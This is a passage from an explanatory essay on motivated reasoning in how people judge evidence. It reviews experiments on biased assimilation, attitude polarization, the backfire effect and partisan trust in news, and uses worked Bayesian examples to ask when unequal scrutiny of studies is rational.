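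Values might explain more of it. Stanley and colleagues asked how compelling each reason was for taking a position, and a person who cares a lot about animals will find their suffering a compelling reason to oppose animal testing. She may also have chosen her side on a gut feeling that came from this concern. Her ratings would then fit her values without being biased.

PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment that comes closer to ruling this out. The researchers wrote arguments with evidence for and against the conclusion. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. People on both the left and the right gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. Since both versions appealed to the same facts and values,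 the conclusion must account for most of the difference in ratings.

These newer studies confirm that people give lower ratings to arguments they disagree with. They provide less support for the claim that people do this because they search their memory for objections, since ratings alone can't show whether such a search took place.

### Believing what one dreads

The people in the enzyme experiments wanted to be healthy, but they had no long-held belief about their enzyme levels to defend. Edwards and Smith's model doesn't require such a wish. A woman who reads that a bridge she knows well is twice as long as she thought will probably suspect a misprint, even if she doesn't care how long it is. Edwards and Smith say their model has no explicit motivational component, and they leave open whether people search for objections because they want to refute an argument.

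Their experiments could hardly separate the effect of belief from the effect of desire, because someone who believes that the death penalty should be abolished normally also wants it abolished. The finding about emotion doesn't separate them either, since a person may feel strongly about a view because she is sure of it or because she wants it to be right.

People can believe something they hope is false. A man whose father and grandfather died young of heart disease might be convinced that his own heart is failing, and hope that he is wrong. When a scan finds nothing, he should accept the result with relief if scrutiny depends on what people want, but wonder whether the machine missed something if it depends on what they believe. If the scan instead showed heart failure, both predictions would reverse.

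In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) asked people before the 2016 American presidential election which candidate they wanted to win and which they expected to win. Of the 811 people in the analysis, 405 expected the result they did not want, including 314 Trump supporters who expected Clinton to win. Everyone then read a report on the polls that made either a Clinton or a Trump victory look likely, and again said who they expected to win.

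People changed their expectations more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. They showed no extra resistance to polls that contradicted their expectations. They moved further towards these than towards polls that confirmed them, partly because many had started out almost certain and could hardly become more confident. Among the 370 people who began less sure, the median shift was 3.1 points on a 100-point scale after welcome polls and 0.7 after unwelcome ones. Whether the polls matched their expectations made little difference (1.8 points if they did, 2.0 if not).

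This is good evidence that wishes affect how people judge evidence, but it doesn't show that prior beliefs have no effect. If someone gives a candidate a 75 percent chance of winning and sees polls with a likelihood ratio of 2, her estimate should rise 11 points, to about 86 percent, if the polls favour that candidate, and fall 15 points, to 60 percent, if they favour the opponent. An unbiased reader therefore moves further when evidence contradicts her expectation. The less confident participants moved about equally far in both cases, so they may have partly resisted evidence they didn't expect.

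In Renner's cholesterol study, by contrast, what people expected mattered more than what they hoped for, and some even doubted good news. The man with the clear scan would react the same way if belief drove his scrutiny. However, only 45 people got an unexpectedly good reading at the second screening, and those whose first reading had been bad had good reason to be puzzled.

Renner asked whether people trusted the test, while Tappin and colleagues measured how far people changed their expectations. The man might welcome the scan, feel more hopeful, and still ask whether it could have missed something. Neither study had people list their objections, so neither can show whether someone in his position searches his memory for reasons to doubt good news.

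If he did, the cause might be fear. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls it "twisted self-deception" when people falsely believe something they do not want to be true. Bioethics Today's *Twisted Self-Deception* gives the example of a jealous husband who notices every sign that his wife is having an affair and overlooks the much stronger evidence that she is not. He doesn't want her to be unfaithful, and he may have had no settled belief about it until jealousy directed his attention. Fear could direct the attention of the man with the clear scan in the same way, and his objections would look just like those produced by a firm belief that his heart was failing.

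## Biased assimilation and whether mixed evidence drives people apart

If people look for flaws mainly in evidence they dislike, two sides of a dispute could move further apart after seeing the same balanced set of studies. Each side would accept the studies that suit it, dismiss the others, and end up more certain than before. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) predicted this in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* and reported that it happened. They claimed that people rate studies that support their views as better (biased assimilation) and that two sides move further apart after seeing the same evidence (attitude polarization). Later experiments have confirmed biased assimilation but have mostly failed to find attitude polarization.

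### The 1979 experiment

Lord and colleagues asked 151 Stanford undergraduates whether they supported the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought research backed their view. They then chose 48 students with strong and consistent opinions, half for the death penalty and half against. Each read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and one concluding that it doesn't.

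One study compared murder rates before and after 14 states adopted the death penalty. The other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, with the death penalty in only one state of each pair. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method can't explain the results.

Students first saw a card with a study's main result and rated, from −8 to 8, how much it had changed their opinions. Next they read about the study's methods, critics' objections, and the researchers' replies. In one version, for example, murder rates were higher in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs of states. Critics said that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite, and the researchers answered that they had tried ten others and got the same result in seven. Students then rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, explained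 their ratings in writing, and rated again how much their opinions had changed. They then repeated these steps for the other study.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the anti-deterrence study, and opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

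When students had seen only the results, both groups said that each study had moved them towards its conclusion. Supporters reported moving up 1.3 points after the pro-deterrence result and down 0.7 after the anti-deterrence result, while opponents reported moving up 0.4 and down 0.9. After reading the details and criticisms, both groups said instead that even the study that contradicted their original view had strengthened it. This fits disconfirmation bias, since the details gave them something to object to. But they had also just written a defence of their ratings, which might have had the same effect.

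### The replication

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reused the original materials with newer dates. As part of a larger experiment, 118 people recruited online in 2014 read one study on each side, as the Stanford students had. The table compares the two sets of results. The first two rows show the pro-deterrence study's rating minus the anti-deterrence study's rating.

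| | Supporters, 1979 (24) | Opponents, 1979 (24) | Supporters, replication (50) | Opponents, replication (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well conducted | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.24 | −2.81 |
| How convincing | +3.2 | −2.2 | +4.10 | −2.22 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.58 | −3.06 |

Biased assimilation is therefore about as large as it was in 1979. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a paper on how the public judges experts, treats it as well established. This does not settle whether such ratings are unreasonable. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried to reduce the bias by getting people to consider the opposite.

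The self-reported shifts also replicated and were nearly twice as large, perhaps because people answered with online sliders. So Guess and Coppock accept that the students reported such shifts in 1979, but dispute whether their opinions had actually changed that way.

### Self-reported and measured change

A person asked how much a study changed her mind has to compare her current view with her memory of her earlier one. A supporter who would have rated herself 6 on a seven-point scale both before and after reading the study might still report becoming more supportive, because she has just been writing about why the other side's study is bad. Researchers can avoid relying on her memory by asking her the same question before and after and subtracting the first rating from the second.

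Several teams have repeated the 1979 experiment with this direct measure, and none found attitude polarization, according to the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. Some individuals may still polarize even if the two groups do not. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that a few people with moderate views became more extreme after reading mixed evidence. Others started out neutral and took a moderate position, which Kuhn and Lao thought was better described as forming an opinion than as polarizing.

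The direct measure can also be misleading when researchers select people for their strong views. Someone who gives an extreme answer one day will often give a slightly milder one the next, even if nothing has happened in between, and this drift could hide real polarization.

### Why random assignment matters

Before-and-after answers show that an opinion changed, but not why. The students in the 1979 experiment also answered repeated questions about the death penalty and wrote essays on it, and either could have affected their opinions. Isolating the effect of the evidence requires a comparison group of similar people who read something else, but everyone in the experiment read the same two studies.

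Guess and Coppock added the missing comparison. They surveyed 1,659 people and invited back the 933 with clear and consistent views on the death penalty. Of these, 686 took part, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Each participant was randomly assigned to read two studies that were both for deterrence, both against it, both inconclusive, or some mixture. Essay writing, repeated questions and drifting answers should affect all the groups about equally, so a difference between groups must come from what they read or from chance.

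They ran two similar experiments on other issues. In one, 1,169 people watched pairs of videos about the minimum wage. In the other, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans read an invented study linking strict gun laws to less gun violence, an otherwise identical study linking them to more, or no study at all. That survey began about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, when opinions on guns were probably hard to change. The table shows how much higher support or belief was among people who got evidence in favour than among those who got evidence against, adjusted for their earlier views or background.

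| Outcome | Supporters of the policy | Opponents of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the death penalty deters crime (1 to 7) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Support for the death penalty (1 to 7) | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Preferred federal minimum wage | +$3.10 | +$1.30 |
| Share wanting stricter gun laws | +8 points | +5 points |

Both sides moved towards the evidence on every measure, although the opponents' shifts on supporting the death penalty and on gun laws could be due to chance. The experiments on the death penalty and minimum wage included follow-up surveys at least ten days later, in which the effects were weaker but still present.

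Another reason the opponents' small shift on the death penalty is weak evidence against a backlash is that they had little room to become more opposed. Opponents who read one study on each side averaged only 1.8 on the seven-point scale. They had more room on the deterrence question, where they averaged 2.5, and there they moved as far as supporters did.

The same participants who rated uncongenial studies as badly conducted were therefore influenced by them. In a draft of the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines an uncle who argues for tighter border security at Thanksgiving dinner. His progressive relative is furious and likes him much less afterwards, but becomes slightly more supportive of spending on the border. Likewise, people may give an argument a low rating because they dislike it, even if it has influenced them. This is a reason to be cautious about the many experiments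 that measure only ratings.

### How mixed evidence could still divide people

Coppock equates attitude polarization with backlash, in which evidence pushes some people away from its conclusion. But mixed evidence could drive two sides apart even without backlash.

Suppose a supporter thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the death penalty deters murder, and an opponent thinks there is a 20 percent chance. They read two equally strong studies, one with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of deterrence and one with a ratio of 4 against. If both readers give both studies full weight, the studies cancel out and neither opinion changes. If each reader instead treats the study they dislike as having a ratio of only 2, the supporter's odds go from 4 to 16 and then down to 8, or 89 percent. The opponent's odds go from 1/4 to 1/2 and then down to 1/8, or 11 percent. Both readers move towards each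 study's conclusion, but they end further apart because they move less for the study they dislike.

The Stanford students described a similar pattern when they had seen only the results. So to find out whether mixed evidence polarizes people, one has to look at those who read both sides, not just show that people move towards one-sided evidence.

In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, people who read one study on each side believed more in deterrence than people who read two inconclusive studies, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. Polarization would have raised belief among supporters and lowered it among opponents. The higher belief in both groups probably arose because an inconclusive study is itself mild evidence against deterrence. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the mixed evidence could have pushed the sides apart by up to about half a point.

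The minimum-wage experiment contains a hint of polarization. Four of its groups watched one video on each side, with different pairs of presenters. In one of these groups, preferred wages were clearly more spread out than among people who watched neutral videos (a standard deviation of $4.28 compared with $2.77). Guess and Coppock point out that this could happen if everyone moved in the right direction but some moved further than others, though such uneven movement is also how mixed evidence could divide people. The spread was much closer to the neutral-video level in the other three groups, so the result may be a fluke or a peculiarity of those two videos.

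### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

The idea that evidence can strengthen the beliefs it contradicts became widely known through research on political falsehoods. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) describes four experiments in which people read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, some of which also included a correction. The corrections often failed to reduce false beliefs among the people most inclined to hold them, and sometimes strengthened those beliefs. For example, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

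Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on a much larger scale. An early version of their work covered 36 topics and 8,100 people, and found a backfire effect only for a correction about Iraq's weapons. Even that result depended on how they worded the correction (Poynter, 2016). In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), they reported tests of 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and concluded that no correction reliably caused backfire.

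Political side still made some difference. Corrections clearly improved people's beliefs on 85 percent of issues for liberals, 96 percent for moderates and 83 percent for conservatives, according to a summary of the results in Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). Nyhan and Reifler later ran a joint study with Wood and Porter. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), an online discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist John Sides credits that study and Coppock's work with tipping the scales against backlash.

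Evidence may still backfire when it comes with an insult. Guess and Coppock suspected that their dry research summaries might be too polite to have this effect. *Confronting Core Issues* describes a test in which the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments attacking each participant's position on the issue they cared about most. These arguments polarized people only when they were contentious and vitriolic. A hostile argument gives readers information about the person making it as well as about the issue, so they may be reacting to the person.

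### Parallel updating

Coppock argues that two sides who disagree normally respond to the same persuasive information by updating in parallel, which means that both move in the same direction but still disagree. The published version of his book, *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022), draws on 23 randomized experiments, according to *Alexander Coppock*, a profile on the website of the research network EGAP.

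In one experiment, some participants read a long, combative newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul that argued for a flat income tax but offered little hard evidence. Among about 1,000 people recruited online, Republicans supported a flat tax more strongly than Democrats, by over a point on a seven-point scale. Among a separate sample of journalists, lawyers, congressional staff and other policy professionals, the gap was about 2.5 points. In both samples, the article moved Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, between half a point and a full point, so the parties remained about as far apart as before.

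Most effects are smaller than this. Coppock puts the typical one at about 5 percentage points and estimates that a third to a half of it remains after ten days. The strongest form of the parallel thesis, that everyone moves by exactly the same amount, is false, as Coppock grants. The minimum-wage videos, for example, moved supporters more than twice as far as opponents. There is much better evidence for the weaker form, that information doesn't move groups in opposite directions.

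It's less clear how often people encounter persuasive information without learning which side it comes from. American support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 demographic groups that the Pew Research Center tracked between 2001 and 2017, but Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on abortion since the 1980s. In *Conversation Among Critics*, Sides asks how much persuasion experiments can explain if politics depends mostly on cues about what one's own group thinks. Coppock's experiments mostly omit these cues. People in ordinary life also choose much of what they read, so two parties could move apart because they see different evidence, even if both would respond to the same evidence in the same way.

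### Moving in parallel but too little

Parallel movement doesn't show that people weigh evidence fairly. Suppose the supporter at 80 percent and the opponent at 20 percent now see only the pro-deterrence study. The supporter gives it its full ratio of 4 and rises to 94 percent, while the opponent treats the ratio as 2 and rises to 33 percent. They have moved almost in parallel, by 13 or 14 points each, even though the opponent discounted the evidence. With the full ratio she would have reached 50 percent, and the gap between them would have shrunk from 60 points to 44.

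Andrew Little, another political scientist in the discussion, argues that theorists were wrong to expect motivated reasoning to cause backlash. In his models, motivated reasoning usually just weakens the effect of information, and he suggests that it may be why the two sides don't converge. James Druckman adds that Coppock neither measured nor manipulated people's motives, so the experiments can't rule out directional motives.

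Political scientists had already argued about this in the case of presidential approval, which tends to rise and fall among Democrats and Republicans together. As Coppock recounts, Alan Gerber and Donald Green took this shared movement as a sign that both parties learn from events. Larry Bartels replied that people who start with different priors but interpret evidence the same way should eventually agree, so a gap that never closes indicates bias. John Bullock then showed that Bartels's conclusion holds only if the truth stays fixed. If a president's performance changes, fair-minded people may never have enough evidence about any one state of affairs to agree.

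People also change their beliefs too little in response to evidence when they have no side to defend. In experiments from the 1960s, participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns, one mostly red and the other mostly blue, and estimated how likely it was that the balls came from each urn. They consistently changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required, although they presumably didn't care about the answer. Changing one's beliefs too little is therefore not in itself a sign of motive. A better sign would be that people discount unwelcome evidence more than equally strong welcome evidence.

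In Guess and Coppock's results on deterrence, each additional study against deterrence lowered supporters' belief by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale of certainty, while each study in favour raised it by only 0.12. Among opponents, a study in favour raised belief by 0.31 points, and a study against lowered it by 0.20. Both sides moved further in response to evidence they disliked, but this doesn't prove that they judged it fairly, because unbiased readers would also move further, as with the election polls. An unbiased supporter who starts at 80 percent would rise 14 percentage points after a study with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour, and fall 30 after an equally strong study against. If she gave the study against half its proper weight, she would fall only 13. The results look more like the unbiased reader's, but the estimates are imprecise, and the certainty scale doesn't convert neatly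 to probabilities.

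## When unequal scrutiny is rational

People on opposite sides of an issue give very different ratings to studies with identical methods, and psychologists often treat this as proof of bias. Their argument has four steps:

1. People give lower ratings to evidence that goes against their views.
2. The evidence on the two sides is equally good, because the experimenters used the same methods in both versions.
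3. A fair judge would give equally good evidence equal ratings.
4. So people who give it unequal ratings are biased.

Experiments have repeatedly confirmed that the ratings differ, and experimenters take care to match the methods. The assumption about the fair judge is easier to attack. Readers see only a description of a study, so they can't tell whether the researchers collected the data carelessly or left out awkward results, but the study's finding is a clue. If a bathroom scale shows that a grown man weighs 12 kilograms, he will conclude that it is broken, even though he has inspected it no more closely than if it had shown 80.

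### A fair reader can trust an unwelcome study less

Suppose a study tests a claim, H, for example that a new way of teaching reading works better than the old one. Two readers agree beforehand that the study has a 70 percent chance of being sound, and that a sound study gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, while a flawed one gives either answer at random. The doubter thinks H has a 10 percent chance of being true, and the believer thinks it has a 90 percent chance. The study then reports that H is true. The table shows how often each reader should expect that result in 1,000 studies like this one.

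| | Doubter (H at 10%) | Believer (H at 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound study, H true | 700 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 63 | 700 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 567 |
| Sound study, H false | 700 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 63 | 700 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7 |
| Flawed study, H true | 300 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 15 | 300 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 135 |
| Flawed study, H false | 300 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 135 | 300 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 15 |
| All reports of H | 276 | 724 |
| Chance that H is true | 78 / 276 = 28% | 702 / 724 = 97% |
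| Chance that the study is sound | 126 / 276 = 46% | 574 / 724 = 79% |

Both readers become more confident in H, the doubter going from 10 to 28 percent and the believer from 90 to 97. But the doubter's trust in the study falls from 70 to 46 percent, while the believer's rises to 79. Neither reader has made a mistake, yet a psychologist who asked them to rate the study would find biased assimilation.

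Both readers have even given the study the same weight. The chance of a report of H is 78 percent if H is true and 22 percent if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.5. The doubter concludes from the report that H is more likely, and the study less reliable, than she thought. Her reasoning meets Kahan's requirement that people weigh new evidence by standards that don't depend on their priors.

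In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999), the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green used a formal model that covers both Bayesian and biased learning to show that biased assimilation can occur in people who follow Bayes' rule. They also faulted experiments that don't account for what participants already know or prefer.

Guess and Coppock's results fit this picture, since both sides moved their views towards the evidence while disagreeing about its quality. The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* shows the same pattern by party. Videos in favour of a higher minimum wage raised the preferred wage by $1.51 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans. Videos against it lowered the preferred wage by $1.38 and $1.05, respectively.

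However, this defence covers only flaws that readers can't see. If the doubter had checked the methods and felt 99 percent sure that the study was sound, the report should have lowered her trust only to 97 percent. In the 1989 caffeine experiment described earlier, participants with a reason to object gave lower ratings even to the study's sample size. An unexpected result may be a reason to suspect careless record keeping, but it isn't a reason to rate the sample size lower.

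### Scientists judging studies of telepathy

In 1993 Jonathan Koehler published two experiments on how prior beliefs affect judgments of scientific evidence. In the first, described in MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), he gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies. They rated studies higher when these agreed with their new beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong. Since the issues were invented, participants had little reason to want either answer.

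For the second experiment, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 members of skeptical organisations. A blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), gives return rates of 38 and 30 percent, or about 74 and 39 people. Each scientist judged a made-up telepathy experiment in which a "receiver" tries to pick out the picture a "sender" in another room is looking at. Koehler varied whether the experiment was well or badly designed and whether it found telepathy.

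Both the skeptics and the parapsychologists gave higher ratings to experiments that supported their own view. The difference was somewhat larger among the skeptics, though this could be due to chance. MacCoun finds it intriguing that the "hard-nosed" skeptics showed the stronger effect, but a larger gap isn't by itself a sign of more bias, because a fair reader with a more extreme prior would also show one. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a skeptic who gives telepathy a one in 1,000 chance of being real should give a negative study an 81 percent chance of being sound and a positive study a 32 percent chance, a gap of 49 points. A parapsychologist who gives telepathy an 80 percent chance should give the positive study a 78 percent chance of being sound and the negative one a 55 percent chance, a gap of 23 points.

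Koehler's experiment can't show whether the scientists were this fair. Parapsychologists and skeptics both had reputations at stake as well as beliefs. They could also see much of what determined the quality of the experiment they were evaluating, such as how the pictures were randomized and whether the judges knew the right answers. The result should not have affected their view of those features. In their written comments, the skeptics at least criticized the well-designed experiments less than the badly designed ones, while the parapsychologists criticized both equally.

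### Counting the same belief twice

Even the doubter in the worked example could easily go wrong. She correctly lowers her trust in the study to 46 percent because she considers H unlikely. If she then updates her original 10 percent using that reduced trust, she ends at 19 percent instead of the correct 28. If she discards the study because she no longer trusts it, she stays at 10.

In both cases she has used her low opinion of H twice, first to discredit the study and then as her starting estimate, which the discredited study barely changes. The correct figure of 28 percent already allows for the chance that the study is flawed.

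Lord and colleagues raised a similar complaint about the students in their death penalty experiment. As MacCoun recounts, they objected that the students, having put more trust in studies that supported their views, then used the evidence "to bolster the very theory or belief" that had justified this unequal trust. They did not object to the unequal trust itself.

Suppose the doubter and the believer both read one study that reports H and then an equally good one that reports the opposite. If they reason correctly, the studies cancel out and they return to 10 and 90 percent. If they double count, by recalculating each study's weight from their new level of trust in it, they end at 5 and 96 percent, so their attitudes polarize. Most experiments that measured beliefs directly have not found polarization, which suggests that people rarely double count this badly. The estimates are too imprecise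 to rule out a milder version.

Double counting also makes the order of the evidence matter. An undecided reader who starts at 50 percent and double counts ends at 57 percent if the study that reports H comes first, and at 43 percent if it comes second. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), argues that what is reasonable to believe can't depend on which piece of evidence a person happened to see first.

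Kelly uses this principle to argue against a view he finds in Lord and colleagues' paper, that people with well-founded beliefs may give more weight to studies that agree with them. The worked example suggests that this view is partly right. The doubter may think less of the study, but she should still update her belief by the full ratio of 3.5.

### Looking for flaws only in hostile evidence

The doubter and the believer examined the study equally closely, but real readers often look harder at evidence they reject. Kelly defends even this extra scrutiny, up to a point. He imagines that Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, doesn't believe in immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they exist. Kelly calls it dogmatism if Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, and thinks no more about it.

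Alternatively, the same suspicion might lead Cebes to study the argument until he finds a real ambiguity that he would otherwise have missed. His disbelief made him look, but he rejects the argument because of the ambiguity, which would be just as serious if a believer in immortal souls had found it. Kelly says the same about wishes. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly wanted to refute arguments that people lack knowledge and free will. He was unreasonable if this wish made him overrate his objections, but any real flaw it helped him find still counts against those arguments.

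In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to judge manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were experts in behaviour modification, and they preferred manuscripts that supported their approach. The manuscripts also contained a relevant typing error that Mahoney had not intended. According to MacCoun, reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice it. Although these reviewers were biased, they were right about the error.

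People also look harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. Finding a plausible one is a good reason to be less convinced, as with the late breakfast in the cholesterol example. In Kelly's version, an opponent of the death penalty who learns that a state with the penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour may suspect a difference in wealth or policing that a supporter never looks for. Scientists likewise spend more effort on results that clash with an accepted theory than on results it already explains, and few people consider this irrational.

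Checking only the opposing evidence leaves a person with a lopsided list of known flaws. Suppose a reader knows of ten studies for her view and ten against it, and half the studies on each side have a serious flaw. If she checks only the opposing studies and finds all five flawed ones, her criticisms are correct, but she counts ten good studies for her view and five against it, when the true count is five each. She could correct this by checking the supporting studies as well, or by assuming that they contain about as many flaws as the opposing ones.

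Kelly accepts this objection for anyone who knows about the tendency. He compares it to hearing about a man, Leopold, only from someone who passes on the bad news and withholds the good. A listener who doesn't know this can reasonably think badly of Leopold, but should reconsider on finding out. Similarly, people who learn, perhaps from research on disconfirmation bias, that they scrutinize evidence against their views more closely should become less confident in the views they have long held.

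*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) argues that Kelly is still too lenient. On this view, extra scrutiny is reasonable only if the reader is in a frame of mind that would let her judge evidence against her view generously. Otherwise, it is irrational for the same reasons that dogmatism is.

Unequal standards can also be reasonable when one kind of mistake costs more than another. MacCoun gives a rule for how sure a person should be before she accepts a claim:

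required probability = cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

If approving a harmful drug is nine times as bad as rejecting a useful one, a regulator should be 90 percent sure that a drug is safe before she approves it. This justifies a high bar for approval but, as MacCoun points out, it doesn't justify misjudging the strength of the evidence for or against the drug's safety.

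### Why party loyalty is hard to separate from belief

All of this makes it difficult to interpret experiments that compare Democrats with Republicans. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand focus on two common designs. The standard experiment switches a study's result, while the other design keeps a message the same and switches the party that endorses it. Random assignment ensures that the groups reading each version are alike, but the switch changes more than how welcome the message is.

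For example, a Democrat who reads that strict gun laws reduce murders may find this both pleasant and probable. If she reads that Republican leaders endorse a policy, she may dislike agreeing with them, but she may also think they have usually been wrong about such policies. Either reaction would lower her rating. If the doubter in the worked example were a Republican and the believer a Democrat, an experimenter would see a 33-point gap in trust between the parties and might attribute it to party loyalty.

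Asking people what they believe beforehand helps somewhat. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and his colleagues compared the political beliefs people reached with those an unbiased Bayesian would have reached. But people also have beliefs about journals, researchers and methods, and experimenters rarely measure all of these. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola writes that most scholars now agree experimenters must manipulate the motive itself, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Randomly assigning people to Spain and Greece teams comes close, but it creates loyalties that hardly matter to anyone.

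Some experiments instead try to create a belief without a wish. *The Theory-Ladenness of Data* describes one that randomly assigned people to read evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded or evidence that they were warm-blooded. The readers came to believe strongly in whichever theory they had read about, and the experiment then tested how this belief affected their judgment of new data. Few people are likely to have much reason to want dinosaurs to be cold-blooded. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading about it. Those who had predicted correctly rated its methods more highly. Belief can therefore produce unequal ratings even when desire has little or no influence.

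Other experiments make participants want a conclusion that they don't already believe. The assigned enzyme diagnoses described earlier tried to do this. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) used money. Participants estimated the chance that they were facing a particular urn, and in some rounds the payoffs gave them a reason to favour it. These payoffs raised their estimates by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Among some participants, the effect was 6.5 points larger in those who did not follow Bayes' rule than in those who did.

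Dickinson (2022), in *Political ideology, mood response, and the confirmation bias*, found in two studies with more than 1,100 Americans in total that political information that clashed with people's ideology clearly worsened their mood. The studies provided weaker evidence that a worse mood went with a stronger bias. These results suggest that people care about the answers to political questions, but people can be upset by evidence and still judge it fairly.

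### Thaler's test with uninformative messages

The economist Michael Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, studied political motives without measuring all of a person's relevant beliefs. Earlier experiments had mostly given people partly informative news and checked whether they responded more to good news than to bad. Thaler lists three that found such a difference and five that did not. People in these experiments changed their beliefs too little in response to any news, which made a small effect of motive hard to detect. Thaler therefore used messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing about what she had to judge.

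In one question, participants learned that the United States had 54 murders per million people in 2008 and guessed the figure for 2016, after eight years under President Obama. Their guess had to be a number they thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below. Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and then reads that the answer is greater than 60. The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and the source is chosen at random. He estimates the chance that it came from True News, and can earn more by answering honestly.

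True News sends this message if the figure is above 60, and Fake News sends it if the figure is below 60. The Republican has said that the figure is equally likely to be above or below 60, so both sources are equally likely to send the message. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and he should not change his view of the source. A Democrat who guessed 45 would get a message about 45, and she should not change her view of the source either, even though her beliefs about crime are different. In the earlier formula for motivated reasoning, only the pull of the wish can then change the odds.

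Thaler studied 897 people who preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought messages favouring their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other party. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. A replication a year later confirmed the results. People's trust in messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between their trust in welcome and unwelcome political messages, so they seem to have both overtrusted the welcome ones and undertrusted the unwelcome ones.

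Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on the political topics. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited their party, and false messages pointed them further in that direction.

This is strong evidence that political motives affect judgment, but the effect is modest. Trust averaged 57 percent, so it was roughly 62 percent for welcome messages and 53 percent for unwelcome ones. People would differ by about this much if they treated the pleasantness of a message as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A single study like the one in the worked example has a ratio of 3.5, so a wish of this strength would slow people's response to good evidence but not stop it.

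The test depends on people reporting their true midpoint. If Republicans guessed lower murder rates than they believed, they would be right to trust a message saying that the rate was higher. Thaler found no sign that people misreported on purpose. Guesses were about as accurate in the first round, when nobody knew that a message would follow, as in later rounds. It is harder to rule out that seeing the question a second time makes people think more and reach an answer that suits their party better. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* uses the same method in reverse, to find out which questions engage a motive.

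### Little's work on what experiments can detect

Andrew Little, a political scientist, has used formal models to study when motivated reasoning looks different from Bayesian reasoning. The formula above shows why the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a woman would give H a 50 percent chance if she had no stake in it, but she wants it to be true, and this wish multiplies her odds by 4, so she reports a belief of 80 percent. After a study with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, her odds are 14 to 1, or 93 percent. A man with no stake in H who starts at 80 percent also ends at 93. As long as her wish stays the same, the two will respond identically to all further evidence. Measuring her belief before the study doesn't reveal the wish, because the 80 percent she reports already includes its effect.

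We can't tell them apart by their trust in sources either. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little (2019) models how wanting to believe one thing affects a person's other beliefs. Someone who wants to believe that a politician has done well may also conclude that the newspapers criticizing her are biased. An impartial person with a high prior opinion of the politician could distrust the same newspapers for the same reason the doubter distrusts the study.

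To detect the effect of a wish, researchers therefore need to vary the wish while keeping the other evidence the same. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, do this by varying the order of information. In their first study, participants learn about real endorsements of ballot propositions, and the experimenters randomly vary which party made the endorsement and when participants hear about it. A Bayesian would end with the same belief regardless of the order. But if an endorsement gives people a motive, it can affect how they judge information they hear later, though not information they have already judged.

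Thaler's test is also limited because it detects only wishes that influence people as they read the messages. If a wish influenced someone's view of crime years ago but has had no effect since, their guess will reflect it, and they will treat the messages as a Bayesian would. The 9-point gap may therefore understate how much motives have affected people's political beliefs.

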